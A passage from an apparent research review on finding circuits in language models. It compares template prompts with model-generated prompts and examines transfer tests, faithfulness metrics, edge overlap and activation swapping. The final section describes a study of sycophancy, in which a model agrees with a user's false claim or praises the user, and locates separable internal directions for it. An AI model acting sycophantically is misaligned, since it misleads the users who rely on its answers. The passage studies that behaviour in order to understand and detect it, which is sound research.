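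Rai and colleagues propose a similar approach based on attribution scores. For each prompt, they find the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. They then cluster prompts with similar sets and find a separate circuit for each cluster.

They tested this on mixtures of the variants from their transfer experiment. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the method put all of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts into groups made up mostly of one variant. The new circuits also clearly worked on different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups.

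The method's groups were not consistently better than random ones when one or both circuits transferred. Rai and colleagues also gave the algorithm the number of variants as an input, because it created too many groups without it. Researchers using generated prompts wouldn't know that number in advance.

If generated prompts are more complex than templates, a circuit found on them might also work on templates more often than the reverse, as with the longer and shorter sums. This is only a guess from a few examples, but it is a reason to test transfer in both directions.

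These tests also need a careful measure of faithfulness, because the usual ratio is unreliable when the model barely favours the right answer. For one agreement prompt in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, the faithfulness error was 0.27 in a circuit with 31 edges and about 80 in a larger one. Generated prompts probably vary more than templates in how strongly the model favours the right answer, so such extreme values could be common.

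The researchers recommend adding up the behaviour over all prompts before dividing. Suppose the full model's behaviour measures 0.50 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, and the circuit falls short by 0.05 on each. Dividing separately for each prompt gives errors of 0.1 and 5, which average 2.55. Adding first gives 0.10/0.51, or about 0.2. This combined error can still be low when the circuit fails completely on a rare frame, so it makes sense to calculate the error for each frame as well.

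## Do circuits found on generated prompts compute something different?

No published study appears to have run the same discovery method on both hand-written and model-written prompts for the same task, so this question has no direct answer yet. The closest evidence comes from a study that used templates written by a language model. Other experiments, mostly on program-generated data, show that comparisons between two circuits can easily be misleading.

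### Heads found with templates that Claude wrote

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude write new templates for a range of circuit tasks, including indirect object identification (IOI). They checked every template, discarded those that failed, and had a program fill the slots. One new IOI template begins with "It was at the" and a place, and another puts the two names in a clause with "while". All the new IOI templates still end in "to" and mention the names as often as the original prompt does.

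Spectral circuit analysis searches for circuits without using corrupted prompts. For each of 100 prompts, it averages the gradients of five paraphrases. These gradients describe how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect the model's error on the task. Within each layer, the method then finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in these averages. A head ranks highly if its weights contribute a lot to those directions and the gradients in its layer mostly point the same way.

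In GPT-2 small, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found with hand-written templates. Ten heads drawn at random from the model's 144 would include about two from that circuit. In a separate test with three random seeds, an average of 9.3 of the top ten heads were in the circuit. The match was weaker for the top 26 heads, of which 16 were in the circuit. The ranking mostly missed the heads that detect repeated names.

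Claude's wordings therefore led to the same leading heads. Either the prompts or the method could explain the missing heads, because both differ from the original study. Zhang and colleagues also ranked heads without looking for edges, and their template rules kept the repeated name that the IOI circuit depends on. Nainani and colleagues had found the same heads but different edges after changing the frame, so agreement on heads only partly answers whether the circuits compute the same thing.

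The same study measured how much rewording a prompt changes the gradients. On IOI, the gradients for two paraphrases of one prompt differed 57% as much as the gradients for two different prompts, each averaged over its paraphrases. The figure was 13% for the simplest agreement task and 81% for a task about coloured objects. These percentages are somewhat inflated, because the averaging brings the gradients of different prompts closer together. The kinds of paraphrase also varied between tasks. Still, the range suggests that a comparison on one task wouldn't answer the question for others.

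### Different edges, similar behaviour

If someone ran the direct comparison, edge overlap would be the easiest result to report, but it can mislead in both directions.

Two circuits can overlap heavily but still behave differently. Hanna and colleagues found the smallest EAP circuit for IOI that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found circuit, and its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for greater-than had a faithfulness of 51%. On subject-verb agreement, they think one missing edge, from the input to the first MLP block, probably explains most of EAP's poor result.

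Circuits with different edges can also behave alike. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this on a copying task with program-generated prompts. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. Four conditions each used words from a different band of frequency in the training data, and a fifth, the control, mixed the bands in their natural proportions. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

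The circuits differed between bands, and those for rarer words were larger. But edges that appeared only in one band's circuits also improved performance on the other bands. The edges shared by most bands kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The researchers also swapped internal activations between bands and found the activations interchangeable.

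Repeated runs on the same band also produced different edges, again with no sign of different behaviour. If two edges carry the same signal, ACDC can remove either one but then has to keep the other. A small difference in the data can determine which one it keeps.

The researchers checked whether their circuit tests could detect a real difference, since otherwise a finding of no difference would be weak evidence. They trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules and a cue that determined which rule applied. One rule required the model to copy from the prompt, and the other required it to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pair. In six of these models, switching off components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. The circuit tests detected this difference when applied to the six models.

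The smallest advantage the transfer test could reliably detect on a circuit's own band was about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The test could not detect differences between token positions or between features inside a component. A replication on subject-verb agreement gave the same pattern in all five models but covered fewer tests.

The most important limit for generated prompts is that only the words varied, while the structure of the task stayed the same. The result suggests that a generator's preference for common or rare words may change a circuit's edges without changing the computation, but it is much weaker evidence about new sentence structures. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement formed two separate groups, depending on the template.

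### Keeping whole components hides the difference

The same study found that the way researchers test a circuit can raise its accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In an edge-level test, they keep only the edges that the search selected, while in a source-level test they keep every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge.

Suppose a head has 100 outgoing edges and the search selects three of them. The source-level test also keeps the other 97, any of which may carry information that the circuit is supposed to work without. If templates and generated prompts led to the same heads but different edges, only an edge-level test could show the difference, because a source-level test would treat the two circuits as identical and give them the same score on either set of prompts.

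### One faithful circuit, two mechanisms

High faithfulness can also hide real differences. When Rai and colleagues combined sums with questions about objects in boxes, they found one circuit that did well on both tasks, although the circuit found for each task separately did not work on the other.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on sums | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
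| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The search mostly combined parts of the two separate circuits. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the circuit for sums, 55% only in the circuit for boxes, and 2% in neither. Across the other pairs of tasks, models and attribution methods that Rai and colleagues tried, between 88% and 99% of the mixed circuit's edges were in at least one of the separate circuits.

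These figures also show a weakness of edge overlap as a measure of how similar two circuits are. The mixed circuit and the circuit for sums both have a faithfulness of 0.92 on sums, but the mixed circuit shares only 43% of its edges with the circuit for sums. If the two are the same size, their Jaccard index is 0.43/1.57, or 0.27.

All of these prompts had fixed formats, but the same thing could happen with generated ones. A generator that writes IOI prompts in many styles may include some that the model solves by tracking repeated names and others that it solves from the meaning of the scene. A circuit containing the edges for both methods could be faithful to the whole set. It would also do well on template prompts, and someone might take this as evidence that the model uses a single general mechanism.

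### How many circuits can one task have?

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for IOI circuits that share as few edges as possible. Their method learns which edges to keep, and after finding one circuit it adds a penalty for choosing the same edges again. Each circuit has to do the task with all edges outside it set to zero, which is a stricter condition than replacing those edges with corrupted activations.

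This produced two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.041). Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 (an index of 0.019). Both circuits ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. When the researchers kept only the edges outside either circuit, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between two names. By these tests, each circuit looks both sufficient and necessary.

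They then found 20 such circuits, and the set of edges shared by every circuit found so far kept shrinking. One circuit had just three edges. When they excluded any one of those edges, the search still found other circuits that did the task well.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid accounts of a task, and that this is how the model normally works. The second conclusion is open to doubt, because a search that adjusts tens of thousands of switches until it gets the right answers may find routes that the full model hardly uses, and preferring one of two names is a lenient test. But if a single set of prompts can yield two circuits with almost no edges in common, low overlap between a circuit found on templates and one found on generated prompts is weak evidence of different mechanisms.

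### A comparison that would answer the question

A fair comparison would vary only the wording of the prompts. For IOI in GPT-2 small, one dataset could come from the 15 original templates. For the other, a language model would write short scenes about two people, naming one of them twice, so that the next word is the other person's name. Both datasets would use the same names and each name order equally often, and a program would corrupt both by replacing the repeated name with a third one.

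A third dataset could pair the same generated clean prompts with corrupted prompts also written by the generator. If only this dataset gave a different circuit, the difference would come from the looser pairing between clean and corrupted prompts, not from the wording of the clean prompts.

The next step is to find circuits of equal size on the template and generated datasets and test each circuit on new prompts from both. Suppose that circuits of 1,000 edges give these average scores:

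| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on templates | Faithfulness on generated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Generated prompts | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The useful comparison is down each column, between circuits tested on the same prompts. Having only 1,000 edges doesn't explain the template circuit's fall from 0.86 to 0.60 on generated prompts, because another circuit of that size scores 0.83 on them. The template circuit must therefore lack something important.

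Circuit size can affect the result, so it makes sense to repeat the test at several sizes. A circuit with 5% of the model's edges may be large enough to contain two mechanisms, as in the mixture of sums and boxes, while one with 1% may not be.

The discovery method also affects how much of the model's accuracy a circuit keeps. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ACDC circuits in the larger models kept 79–99% of it, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept only 2–15%. But ACDC is slow, and the whole extraction took about 736 GPU-hours.

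### How much difference is noise?

Each source needs several independent draws of prompts. For templates, a draw means new names, places and objects. For generated prompts, it should mean running the generator again with the same instructions, so that the noise floor includes the variation in its output. Finding one circuit per draw, with five draws from each source, would give ten pairs of circuits within each source and 25 pairs across them. If circuits from the same source typically differ by 0.03 when tested on the same prompts, the gap of 0.23 in the example is far outside the noise, and the gap of 0.02 is within it.

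*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced circuits in Qwen2.5-7B with templated prompts that ask the model to rate something, then traced them again after rewording the instruction. On one language-inference task, rewording changed the circuit about as much as resampling the data did. The circuits for the two wordings had an edge overlap of 74.9%, while circuits found on two halves of the original data overlapped by 65–70% (random circuits overlapped by less than 5%). Without the split-half overlap as a noise floor, the difference between the two circuits might look like a sizeable effect of wording.

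Scores from half a dataset are noisier than scores from a whole one, so this baseline may be too easy to meet, and full-size samples would be better. Renaming the fields in the prompt had a larger effect, lowering the overlap by another 10 to 25 percentage points.

### What each result would mean

The transfer scores and the overlap could combine in several ways.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
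| Both circuits work on both sets, and their overlap is at the noise floor | The source of the prompts made no detectable difference |
| Both circuits work on both sets, but their overlap is below the noise floor | The circuits use interchangeable edges, or both contain the same mixture of mechanisms |
| The generated circuit works on templates, but the template circuit fails on generated prompts | The generated prompts require something that the templates don't |
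| The template circuit works on generated prompts, but the generated circuit fails on templates | Confounds or rare sentence patterns took up edges in the generated circuit |
| Neither circuit works on the other set | The model uses different mechanisms, or the two datasets represent different tasks |

Researchers would need to recheck the labels and pairs before accepting the last explanation, because a generator that misunderstood the task could produce the same result. The other rows can also be ambiguous. Rai and colleagues point out that when only one circuit transfers, one mechanism may include the other, or two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap.

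Finding separate circuits for groups of similar prompts would help to tell these cases apart. Researchers could group the generated prompts by their attribution scores and also test the template circuit on each group. If it scores 0.85 on one group and 0.20 on another, the average hides the circuit's failure on part of the data. If it scores about 0.60 on every group, it more likely lacks something the model needs for all the generated prompts. Random groups of the same sizes would show how much the scores vary by chance. Rai and colleagues treat their own groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, because similar attribution scores don't prove that the model processes two prompts in the same way.

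### Swapping activations between sources

Transfer tests show whether a circuit produces the right behaviour, but two circuits could both produce it using the same heads to carry different information. To check whether the heads carry the same information, researchers can take an activation from a run on a generated prompt and insert it into a run on a template prompt with a different answer.

The four IOI heads that steer later heads away from the subject's name would be a good place to test this. On templates, what these heads pass on depends more on the subject's position than on the name. Generated scenes can mention the subject almost anywhere, so the heads might rely more on the name there. Suppose that, on a template prompt, replacing the heads' outputs with those from another template prompt lowers the logit difference by 4.5, but using outputs from a generated prompt lowers it by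 only 1.5. The heads would then be computing something partly different on generated prompts, even if both circuits included them.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, made swaps like these between hand-written templates. They had found a very small circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, with 18 neurons in the MLP blocks and one attention head. Activations from one template could control the verb in another, so the circuit seems to represent singular and plural in a similar way across sentence structures. But activations from sentences with nothing between the subject and the verb had only a weak effect on the other templates.

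In free text, researchers also have to decide which tokens correspond before they can swap anything. The last token is easy to match, but a subject that a story mentions four times has no single counterpart in a template.

### From controlled prompts to freer ones

Some researchers find a mechanism on controlled prompts and then test it on less controlled text. Yao and colleagues found their agreement circuit with templates such as "The key to the cabinet", then tested it on 80 examples from Wikipedia articles. They wrote a partner sentence for each example by hand, changing the subject's grammatical number.

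Replacing the circuit's activations with averages measured how necessary the circuit was, and replacing them with those from the partner sentence measured how sufficient it was.

| Test sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original type of template | 78% | 83% |
| Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The small drop is good evidence that the circuit isn't specific to its templates, although 80 examples is a small sample. The circuit still failed on templates with an added adverb, so working on natural text didn't mean it would work after every small change.

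*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) applied a similar approach to induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by copying what came next the first time. It used artificial sequences to identify four such heads in the model OLMoE. On ordinary web text, removing them reduced the model's accuracy on repeated passages 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers.

The best example for sycophancy concerns directions in activation space, and no one has traced a circuit from them. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model has separate representations for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true claim and praising the user. Their controlled prompts use arithmetic and simple facts. For example, a user states that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. They varied whether the claim was true and whether the response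 contained praise, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when no one suggested an answer.

They also tried to prevent the direction for praise from merely detecting certain words. They varied the adjectives and sentence structures and included phrases that resemble praise but aren't, such as "perfectly adequate".

The direction for each behaviour is the average activation with the behaviour minus the average without it. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, so the directions were nearly perpendicular. The direction for praise stayed separate from both throughout. Adding one of these directions to the model's activations changed the corresponding behaviour and had little effect on the others.

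Vennemeyer and colleagues then used two outside benchmarks. SycophancyEval has more complex prompts and includes questions the model may be unable to answer correctly. SYCON-Bench has multi-turn conversations that follow no template and in which the pressure to agree is implicit. They report that the behaviours remained separable in these harder settings.

This approach doesn't always work. For example, the heads Pandey identified for sycophancy about facts had little effect on agreement about matters of opinion. Using freer prompts can therefore show where a mechanism stops working.

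Researchers who test a circuit found on templates with other prompts can't learn what replaces it there unless they also search for circuits on those prompts. In the Wikipedia test, replacing the agreement circuit's activations with their averages removed 73% of the model's preference for the right verb form. The remaining 27% could come from weaker parts of the same mechanism or from another mechanism that the templates never activated.
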